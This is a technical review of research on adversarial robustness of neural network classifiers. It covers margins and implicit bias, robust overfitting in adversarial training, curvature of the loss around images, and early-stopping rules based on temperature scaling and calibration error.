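The normalized margin grew by a factor of 21 in this experiment, but robustness to small perturbations of test images hardly changed. The normalized margin is measured relative to the weights, so converting it to a distance in the input requires knowing how quickly it changes as the input moves, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, an attacker must move a training example by at least its normalized margin divided by β to get it misclassified. Lyu and Li suggest that β may also have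 changed during training.

For fully connected ReLU networks, β is at most 1, so the distance from each training example to the decision boundary is at least the normalized margin. But if that margin is 0.001, the true distance could be almost any larger value. The theorem also covers only training examples, whereas adversarial error depends on the distance from test examples to the boundary.

A network with a larger normalized margin can have training examples much closer to its decision boundary. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example, shown here with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 training examples. Example *i* is 100 in position *i* and zero elsewhere, and half the examples belong to each class. Both networks below have one ReLU neuron per example. Neuron *i* takes only input *i*, and the network adds that neuron's output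 if example *i* is positive and subtracts it if example *i* is negative.

| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of neuron *i* on input *i* | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bias of each neuron | −1 | 0 |
| Margin on every training example | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision | at least 50 | 2.83 |

The network without biases achieves the same margins with smaller weights, so its normalized margin is larger, but it is far easier to fool. On a positive example, all 5,000 neurons for the negative class are exactly at the point where they switch on. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of their inputs, which makes each neuron subtract 0.0004 from the output. Together they subtract 2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. In the network with biases, these neurons stay off until the attacker has changed one of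 their inputs by 50.

### Why training can favour the less robust network

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens for a class of datasets in which each example has *d* values and length $\sqrt d$, and any two examples are nearly perpendicular. The theorem applies to datasets of at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$ examples, where *p* is the largest absolute inner product between two examples. It covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with biases, whose weights satisfy the KKT conditions.

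Let $y_i$ be 1 or −1 according to the class of example $x_i$. For every such network, a single vector proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ fools it on the whole training set. The attacker subtracts the vector from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length is

$$\|z\| = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}\right)$$

where *m* is the number of training examples and each class makes up at least a share *c* of them. Yet a two-layer network exists that classifies the same examples correctly and requires a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt d$.

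If the number of examples grows in proportion to *d*, which requires *p* to stay bounded, a perturbation of constant length is enough, even though the examples get longer as *d* grows. For random points on a sphere, the theorem allows only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the perturbation then has a length of about $d^{1/4}$. For *d* = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the perturbation is about 10 long and the examples 100.

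The argument relies on the KKT conditions, which force each neuron's weight vector to be a weighted sum of training examples. In a neuron that raises the output, positive examples enter this sum with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign, and the signs are reversed in a neuron that lowers the output. Subtracting *z* therefore reduces the input to every neuron that raises the output and increases the input to every neuron that lowers it. Some of the neurons that lower the output may be off at first, so Vardi and colleagues bound how far below zero their inputs can be. Part of the perturbation brings those inputs up to zero, and the rest changes the decision.

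The vector *z* can be short because it is the sum of *m* steps, one along each training example, each of size proportional to 1/*m*. The steps' effects on the output add up, but the steps are nearly perpendicular, so their combined length is only about $\sqrt m$ times the length of one step. Many small changes add up in the same way in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis of a single neuron.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on more examples than the theorem allows, up to $d^{1.5}$ for *d* between 100 and 1,000. Training continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the examples then had margins within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ made the network misclassify all of these. Making the network 80 times wider hardly changed the perturbation length required. The labels were random, so the networks could not learn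 to classify new examples, and the theorem also applies only to training points.

### Accurate on new data but easy to fool

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to test examples. The data form *k* clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. Each example is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate.

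The training set needs about *k* examples, up to logarithmic factors, to include every cluster. If gradient flow brings the training loss of a two-layer ReLU network low enough, the weights converge to a direction with low test error, regardless of the network's width. But a perturbation of length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2k)})$ changes the network's decision on almost every test example, where *c* is now the smallest share of clusters in either class. A different two-layer network is just as accurate and withstands any perturbation of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

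The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a typical example is about as long as the cluster's centre, yet the trained network still classifies the example correctly. At this noise level, the theorem allows up to about $\sqrt d$ clusters, and with that many, an attacker needs a perturbation of length only about $d^{1/4}$. The same vector works, up to its sign, on almost all test examples and on every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. This matches observations that one perturbation can fool a real network on many images and that a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

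Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing two classifiers. The first is a linear classifier whose weights are a signed sum of all the cluster centres. The second is a ReLU network with one neuron per cluster and a negative bias that keeps each neuron off for all other clusters. With 10,000 inputs and 100 exactly perpendicular centres, the decision boundary is at a distance of 10 from each centre for the linear classifier and 50 for the ReLU network. Near an example, the linear classifier responds to changes in the direction of any of the 100 centres, while the ReLU network responds only to changes in the direction of one. They prove that a trained ReLU network, although it isn't linear, also responds to changes in the directions of many centres.

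The harm depends on the number of clusters, $k$. With only two, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is about as large as $\sqrt d$, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained network is less robust than the alternative. The theorem also doesn't describe how robustness changes before the weights reach their final direction, so a network could become steadily more robust throughout training and still end up far less robust than the most robust one.

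### When a different activation function helps

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, look for a network that training would make robust on similar clusters. They replace each ReLU with a polynomial version. For a neuron with weights *w*, its output is

$$\frac{[\max(0,\, w^\top x)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With *p* = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger *p* multiplies the ReLU's output by (cos θ)^(*p* − 1), where θ is the angle between *w* and *x*. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that aren't closely aligned with its weights.

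This changes what the neurons learn. When training starts from very small weights, the neurons' weights change direction first and grow later. An ordinary ReLU neuron turns towards an equally weighted sum of the examples that activate it, which leads it to the average direction of a class. With *p* = 3, examples closer to the neuron's own direction count for more. If the neuron's cosines with two cluster centres are 0.8 and 0.4, examples from the first cluster count four times as much as those from the second, so the neuron tends to settle on a single cluster.

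Min and Vidal scale the cluster centres to length 1 and analyse the two classifiers that these networks should learn. With *K* clusters, the critical ℓ2 perturbation is about $1/\sqrt K$ for the ordinary ReLU classifier (0.32 for ten clusters) and about 0.71 for a polynomial one with *p* of at least 2. They prove these distances for classifiers they construct by hand, but only conjecture that training reaches such classifiers when *p* = 1 or when *p* is at least 3 but not too large. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis of the early phase of training and with experiments.

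In one experiment, they trained networks with 2,000 neurons for 200,000 epochs on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The networks came close to the predicted classifiers, and the one with *p* = 3 was much more robust. Networks that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even also became more robust as *p* increased, with slightly higher test accuracy than the ordinary ReLU network. But their neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the cluster theory can't fully explain this improvement.

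Networks with the polynomial activation are also homogeneous, so the normalized margin can grow in both robust and fragile networks, depending on the activation function and the data. In Min and Vidal's account, the neurons settle into their directions near the start of training. This can explain why a network ends up easy to fool, but not why it would become more vulnerable late in training.

### Robustness that appears late

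*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports that networks can eventually become robust without adversarial training. Grokking is an improvement on test data that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues looked for a similarly late improvement in accuracy under attack, which they called delayed robustness.

Humayun and colleagues attacked test images with PGD throughout training, under ℓ∞ limits from 0.03 to 0.20. An 18-layer ResNet without batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10, began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 weight updates. By 200,000 updates, its accuracy under attack was almost the same as on ordinary images. A small fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images also began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 updates, or 2,000 epochs at its batch size of 200. The researchers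 saw the same effect in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a small language model when they perturbed the vectors that represent its text.

They explain it by how a ReLU network divides the input space into many small regions. The network is exactly linear within each region, and a region ends where some neuron switches on or off. To estimate how densely these switching points surround an image, they draw a small shape around it and count the neurons that are on at some corners and off at others. In their experiments, this density fell early in training, rose, and then fell again. During the second fall, the switching points moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary, and accuracy under attack rose.

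A network that is linear over a larger area isn't automatically more robust, though, because a linear function can have a steep gradient.

The measurements also need a check for saturation, which probably explains why Yang and colleagues' "super-fitted" networks appeared to withstand PGD. An attack based on margins would show whether the CIFAR-10 ResNet had really become robust. The attack's steps may also be too small for the largest limit, 0.20. Outside MNIST, Humayun and colleagues used ten steps of 0.0156, which can move a pixel by at most 0.156 if the attack starts at the original image.

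*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives another example of delayed robustness, in a fully connected network with residual connections trained on MNIST.

### Which predictions conflict

Lyu and Li's theorem is consistent with the proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues that trained networks are easy to fool. Both papers use the theorem to determine where training leads. Lyu and Li compare a network with itself at earlier epochs, while the other two papers compare the network at the end of training with a more robust one that gradient flow doesn't find. The proofs do conflict with the broader expectation that a growing normalized margin will eventually make a network robust. When Frei and colleagues' data has many clusters, no amount of further training can bring a two-layer ReLU network close to the robustness of the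 best one.

Delayed robustness would also conflict with this result if it occurred on the same clusters and held against perturbations longer than about $\sqrt{d/k}$. Humayun and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from deeper networks and natural images, which the proofs don't cover.

The 2019 training curves and Lyu and Li's MNIST results show opposite trends in robustness, but they may describe different stages of training. Accuracy under attack could fall while the test loss begins to rise, then recover once the training loss is extremely small. Humayun and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the 2019 curves in this way. With 128 images per update, a common choice, 10,000 updates on CIFAR-10 would take about 26 epochs, and 200,000 would take about 510. Their ResNet would then have gained robustness during roughly the same period that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' network lost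 it, after about epoch 50.

The two experiments differed in other ways. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalization, and their smallest attack was almost 40 times larger than the one in the 2019 curves. Humayun and colleagues report that grokking doesn't occur with batch normalization. Training the same network with and without batch normalization, and attacking both versions at the same sizes with a scale-invariant loss, would show whether the disagreement is real.

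## Later experiments on training length and robustness, from 2020

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks trained on few or no adversarial examples became more vulnerable late in training. Most later experiments that tracked robustness from epoch to epoch used full adversarial training. Networks in these experiments also lost robustness late in training, a pattern that researchers call robust overfitting.

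### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks to minimize

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\,\theta)$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on training image $x_i$, and training changes the weights θ to lower the sum of these losses. This version uses only the attacked images, unlike the one that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed.

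The main experiment trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. PGD took ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Ordinary test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

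Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In each pair below, the first figure comes from the epoch with the lowest adversarial test error, and the second is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Attack limit | Adversarial test error | Ordinary test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
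| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% → 26.4% | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% → 62.5% | 37.5% → 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% → 94.8% | 40.1% → 63.2% |

(The paper gives three different ℓ2 limits for ImageNet, so the table leaves it out.)

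Ordinary test error fell in five of the eight rows, so a researcher watching only that measure would often have missed the loss of robustness. The ImageNet figures are less reliable than the others. For these, Rice and colleagues trained published networks further, and the results fluctuated so much that the ordinary error in the ℓ∞ run had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over the last five epochs. Picking the best epoch from a curve this noisy exaggerates the later decline.

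Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate gradually instead of cutting it suddenly, and adversarial error still rose late in training. On SVHN, it began to rise before any cut in the rate. Wider networks were more robust overall, but they too lost robustness when training continued.

### Remedies that matched early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tested common remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer ResNet and CIFAR-10. They tuned each remedy to its best setting and compared it with early stopping on 1,000 validation images:

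| Remedy | Lowest adversarial test error | Final adversarial test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights (weight decay) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another network | 40.2% | 47.1% |

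Only training with the extra images matched early stopping by the end of training, but its error still varied by about four percentage points between epochs. Combining the extra images with early stopping gave an error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, narrowed the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In adversarial training, weight decay removed robust overfitting only when it was so strong that the network fitted its training data badly. Limiting the size of the weights can therefore make a network less overconfident without keeping it robust.

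Early stopping also accounted for much of newer methods' apparent progress. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on original images against stability under attack, had a published adversarial error of 43.4%, measured at an early epoch. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training early, the resulting model's error under the same attack was 42.3%.

### Robust overfitting compared with gradient overfitting

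In both patterns, the network misclassifies more attacked test images late in training, often while misclassifying fewer of the original images. The patterns differ in what the network trains on and in how its loss relates to its error.

In gradient overfitting, a network trained mostly or entirely on original images has rising loss but falling error on original test images. Robust overfitting occurs in networks trained on attacked images, and it is overfitting in the ordinary sense because loss and error on attacked test images both rise.

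The attacks also differed in size. The limit of 8/255 is about 40 times the 0.08% of the pixel range in the 2019 training curves.

Rice and colleagues' results support one part of the 2019 claim, that a falling test error can hide growing vulnerability. The results don't show whether vulnerability is linked to test loss, because Rice and colleagues report only error rates for original images. They write in a footnote that in standard training the test loss "tends to gradually improve". In the 2017 runs, the test error gradually improved but the cross-entropy did not.

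### What standard and adversarial training have in common

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, argue that robust overfitting comes from the part of adversarial training that it shares with standard training. They expand the loss on an attacked image to second order:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\approx \mathcal{L}(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

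Here *g* is the input gradient, and *H* contains the second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves around the image. $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the clean loss, the loss on the original image, and the remaining terms approximate the loss damage. Adversarial training reduces both the clean loss and the damage, while standard training reduces only the clean loss. If minimizing the clean loss causes the problem, standard training should have it too, and probably more severely.

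To check this, Li and Spratling trained a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in both ways for 200 epochs. The gap in loss damage between training and test images grew throughout training in both cases and was larger in standard training. The input gradients on training and held-out images also diverged after the first cut in the learning rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already reported a gap of this kind in 2019, although Li and Spratling call the divergence novel. Its reappearance in a much larger network supports the earlier observation about gradients.

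Li and Spratling's results don't confirm that adversarial error rises late in standard training. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the network trained in the standard way got almost every attacked image wrong, so its error could hardly rise further. They rely instead on the loss damage, which can grow just because the logits grow.

### Subtracting the clean loss

Li and Spratling then changed the training loss. Starting from adversarial training with a single-step attack, they subtracted a share α of the clean loss, with α between 0 and 1:

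$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x)$$

As α increased, the gap between the losses on attacked training images and attacked test images shrank. In another experiment, they added a penalty on the input gradient to standard training:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)+\beta\,\|\partial_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2$$

Increasing β also shrank the gap. Li and Spratling present both results as plots and don't list the values.

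These experiments are stronger evidence than curves that rise together, because they change a suspected cause. But subtracting the clean loss also means that larger logits reduce the training loss by less. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 on a training image and 1 after the attack. Multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above 1 lowers the adversarial loss at a rate of 0.27 per unit of that multiplier, and the clean loss at a rate of 0.24. The combined loss then falls at a rate of 0.15 with α = 0.5, and only 0.03 with α = 1. The gap could therefore shrink partly because the logits stay smaller.

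The gap between training and test images could also shrink because the network learns less. With α = 1, only the loss damage remains, and a network that gives the same output for every image has none. A small gap is useful only if the network still classifies attacked test images well.

Li and Spratling provide that information in a separate comparison, which uses an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy under attack at the most robust epoch and at the end of training, and the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on test images at the end of training.

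| Training | Most robust epoch | End | Drop | Gradient norm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.61% | 0.00% | 2.61 | 276 |
| PGD training | 46.50% | 40.42% | 6.08 | 30.9 |
| PGD training with a gradient penalty | 46.45% | 41.90% | 4.55 | 21.2 |
| PGD training with a curvature penalty (CURE) | 46.24% | 42.38% | 3.86 | 17.9 |
| PGD training with a logit penalty (AdvLC) | 48.73% | 45.11% | 3.62 | 18.0 |
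| PGD training with two teacher networks (KDSA) | 47.92% | 46.15% | 1.77 | 19.4 |

AdvLC is Li and Spratling's own method, which penalizes the largest changes in the logits between an original image and its attacked version.

The gradient penalty reduced the drop by only about a quarter. When Li and Spratling added it to single-step adversarial training, the drop grew slightly, from 7.58 to 7.98 points. They attribute this weak effect to the gradients on training images, which shrink late in training even without a penalty. A penalty measured on those images then has little effect, even if the gradients on test images are large.

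The last three methods also ended with similar gradient norms, between 17.9 and 19.4, but KDSA lost only half as much robustness as the other two. So something besides the average size of the input gradient must affect how much robustness a network loses. This qualifies the 2019 explanation, which relies on growing gradients.

In the row for standard training, the network was most robust when it was nearly untrained and classified only 44% of original images correctly. By the end of training, it classified 95% of them correctly, but none under attack. Robustness therefore fell as test error fell, but the comparison does not show what happened after the test loss reached its minimum, which is when gradient overfitting occurs.

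Li and Spratling propose another cause that applies only to adversarial training. As the loss surface around the images becomes more curved, attacks that follow the gradient find less effective perturbations, so training on them restrains the gradients less. To test this, they weakened the attacks by shrinking the perturbations or reversing the sign of some of their values, then trained a robust network on the perturbed images for one epoch. The loss surface became more curved when the attacks were weaker.

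They acknowledge that they can't explain why minimizing the clean loss makes the gradients on training and unseen images diverge.

### Curvature around training and validation images

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how quickly the input gradient changes near an image. They shifted every pixel value up or down at random by *h* = 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the change in the gradient:

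$$\text{Curv}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\partial_x\mathcal{L}(x+h v_i)-\partial_x\mathcal{L}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a vector of random signs, and the researchers averaged over *n* = 10 such vectors. They tracked this curvature while training 18-layer ResNets in the standard way, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 200 on ImageNet.

Curvature on training images rose at first, then fell once the network began to overfit, around epoch 20 on CIFAR-100. On validation images it kept rising until the end of training. This resembles the gap in gradients found in 2019 and extends the pattern to a dataset with larger and more varied photographs.

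Garg and colleagues attribute the fall on training images to growing logits, which saturate the softmax until its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image. In a small example with two-dimensional data, they saw the logits separate late in training while the decision regions hardly changed.

A two-class network with linear logits reproduces this rise and fall. If its margin on an image is *s* for a correct decision or −*s* for an incorrect one, and *s* grows only because the logits do, the curvature is proportional to $s^2q(1-q)$, where *q* is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.20 at *s* = 1, 0.41 at *s* = 3 and 0.005 at *s* = 10. It is the same for both decisions, because the loss on a confident mistake is almost a straight line.

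If the logits were linear around validation images, larger logits alone would therefore eventually reduce the curvature there as well. The measured curvature kept rising, so either the logits must be nonlinear near these images or more of the images must lie close to a decision boundary. Nonlinearity matters most on confident mistakes, where the loss is roughly minus the margin, so any curvature in the margin carries over to the loss and grows with the logits. The average curvature over validation images could therefore rise without correctly classified images becoming easier to fool.

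Garg and colleagues suggest that rising curvature supports early stopping as a way to limit vulnerability, citing Rice and colleagues. But the evidence from Rice and colleagues came from adversarial training, and Garg and colleagues didn't attack their own networks. Their result agrees with the 2019 observation about gradients but doesn't test the claim about vulnerability.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous training images

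Garg and colleagues developed their measure to find images that a network has memorized. They gave wrong labels to 1% of MNIST images, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and averaged each image's curvature over training. The mislabelled images had some of the highest values. On CIFAR-100, with 1% of labels changed, a mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one in about 91% of random pairs.

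The measure also exposed errors in the original datasets. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. If two such images differ even slightly, a network that fits both labels must place a decision boundary in the tiny space between them.

Sanyal and co-authors argued in 2021 that memorizing wrong labels is one cause of adversarial vulnerability. A simple geometric model shows how this could happen with almost no effect on test error. Suppose that a mislabelled image creates a ball of wrong decisions with radius *r*, in a space where images vary in *k* directions and are evenly spread. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε can push any image within ε of the ball into it. The number of images inside the ball or within reach of it is

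$$\Big(\frac{r+\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^k$$

times the number inside. With ε = *r* and *k* = 10, that is 1,024 times as many. If such balls contain one test image in 100,000, they add 0.001 percentage points to the test error but make about 1% of test images vulnerable.

Memorizing wrong labels could raise vulnerability without larger logits, while ordinary test error falls for other reasons. This would happen mainly while the network is still fitting its last few training images, so a rise in vulnerability that continued long after training error reached zero would need another explanation. The 2019 network may have been memorizing wrong labels, but the published curves can't show it. This possibility qualifies the 2019 claim, since test loss and vulnerability could rise together even if growing gradients weren't the original cause.

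Images can be hard to learn even when their labels are correct. In a theoretical model of adversarial training, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that adding more hard examples to the training set improves accuracy on hard test examples but reduces accuracy on the same examples under attack. Accuracy also rises while robustness falls in gradient overfitting, but here the cause is the mix of training data, and the theorem doesn't describe how either changes over epochs.

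A 2022 study by Dong and co-authors, which Li and Spratling summarize, traced robust overfitting to the network becoming overconfident about hard training images. The usual "one-hot" labels encourage this because they assign a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to all others, even if the image is ambiguous. To match such a label on a blurry image that could be a cat or a dog, the network has to memorize the image.

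KDSA, the method with the smallest drop in Li and Spratling's table above, softens the one-hot labels. It uses the predictions of two previously trained networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, as additional targets. It reduced the late drop in robustness from 6.08 to 1.77 points and raised final accuracy on original images from 83.58% to 85.15%. This fits the idea that one-hot labels contribute to robust overfitting, although the two extra networks may also help in other ways.

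In standard training, one-hot labels also encourage the logits to keep growing. Overconfidence about hard images could therefore contribute to both the rising test loss and the falling robustness. But the evidence that it reduces robustness comes from adversarial training.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The study found that the network stopped using many of these features between the most robust epoch of adversarial training and the last. The pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This explanation covers only robust overfitting and does not affect the 2019 claim.

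### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the full 2019 measurement on transformers or larger photographs, recording test loss, input gradients and error under a strong attack throughout standard training. Several recent studies cover parts of it.

The closest match for adversarial error comes from networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer graph networks to assign scientific papers to subjects, using Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of papers linked by citations. After every epoch, they measured accuracy on the original graph and on graphs in which an attacker had changed some links.

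Accuracy on the original graph rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then declined. This supports the 2019 finding that standard training can continue past the point of greatest robustness without visibly reducing ordinary accuracy. However, changing links in a graph is very different from changing pixels slightly, and Ennadir and colleagues don't report the test loss.

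They also prove an upper bound on how far an attack of size ε can move the output of a network with *T* layers after *t* epochs:

$$\gamma=\varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big)$$

Here $W_0^{(i)}$ contains the initial weights of layer *i*, and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights that training approaches. Ennadir and colleagues take the growth of this bound to explain why longer training makes networks more vulnerable, but an upper bound can rise without the true value rising. After 100 epochs, the factor $2^t$ is about $10^{30}$ for each layer, which makes the bound far too loose to be informative about a real network. Ennadir and colleagues note that the bound grows much more slowly with a small learning rate, and if the loss is strongly convex, it has a form that shrinks with *t*. The bound also applies to changes in the output, which can grow with the logits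 even if no decision changes. The measured curves are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) found no such decline in robustness for large photographs. They studied networks that learn from ImageNet photographs without labels, for example by giving similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. With SwAV and MoCoV3, two methods of this kind, longer training left robustness unchanged or slightly improved it. Robustness to one perturbation applied to every image improved the most.

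This is evidence against the idea that long training makes every network more fragile, as is the delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues reported. It doesn't contradict the 2019 claim, because these networks don't learn their main features by minimizing cross-entropy on class labels.

Strong attacks with the usual limits on perturbation size can also hide a change in robustness late in standard training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy. The study therefore used weaker attacks, which kept differences between networks visible. Comparisons between epochs have a similar problem, as Li and Spratling's standard network showed. The 2019 experiment avoided it by using very small perturbations. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the network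 on each image would also avoid it.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared three ways to make a Swin Transformer robust during 100 epochs of training: full adversarial training, single-step adversarial training and a penalty on input gradients at the original images. Single-step training collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under the single-step attack it had trained on, but only 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps.

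Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting, which appears only on held-out images, because a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. The network with the gradient penalty didn't collapse, which agrees with the 2019 evidence that smaller input gradients protect a network. This result doesn't show how robustness would change in a transformer trained without any protection.

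Avoiding the collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using a single-step method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The network never collapsed, but it still became slightly less robust late in training.

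## Choosing when to stop training, and what the remedies change

A network can reach its lowest test loss, lowest test error and lowest adversarial error at three different epochs, so the stopping rule affects how robust the final network is. Early stopping traditionally meant keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In 2017 Soudry and colleagues recommended using validation error instead, because the loss can rise while the network's decisions improve. More recent rules use the loss again, but first subtract the part of it that a simple correction after training can remove.

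### Temperature scaling

The correction divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, called the temperature:

$$q_k^{(T)}(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

The researcher trains the network as usual, then fixes the weights and picks the temperature *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. Because *T* is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, so the network's decision stays the same on every image, attacked or not.

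Suppose a two-class network gets 90 of 100 validation images right, and its logits always differ by 6. It then gives its chosen class a probability of 99.8%, and its average loss is 0.60. The best temperature lowers this probability to 90%, which requires a logit difference of log 9, or about 2.2, so *T* is 6/2.2, or about 2.7. The loss falls to 0.33, but the network still gets 10 images wrong.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that exactly one temperature *T* minimizes the held-out loss as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out image. At that temperature, the measured loss equals the loss we would expect if the network's probabilities were right. If the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and temperature scaling makes the network completely confident. This can easily happen when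 the validation set is too small. One safeguard is to require *T* to be at least 1.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that always preserves the predicted class. More flexible corrections, such as multiplying the logits by a matrix, can change the predicted class and therefore the test error.

### Calibration error and refinement error

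Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, base a stopping rule on this correction. They start from a known way to split the expected loss. Let $f(X)$ be the probabilities the network gives for a random input *X*, and let *C* be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive those same probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log f_Y(X)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k\log\frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\Big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k C_k\log C_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

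where *Y* is the correct class. The calibration error is zero when the stated probabilities match the frequencies, for example when 80% of the images that the network calls "80% cat, 20% dog" show cats. The refinement error measures how uncertain the class remains once the network's output is known.

Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is also the lowest expected loss achievable by replacing the network's probabilities with a function of those probabilities alone. The best replacement for each output is the frequency *C*, since cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The calibration error is the loss this replacement removes.

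The example network had the same confidence on every image, so temperature scaling removes its calibration error completely. Here is the same network at an earlier epoch, when it made more mistakes but was less confident:

| | Earlier epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Logit difference | 2 | 6 |
| Loss | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Calibration error | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| Refinement error | 0.42 | 0.33 |

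The loss rises by 0.17 even though the network has become better at distinguishing the classes. The later epoch is the better choice for a researcher who plans to correct the probabilities.

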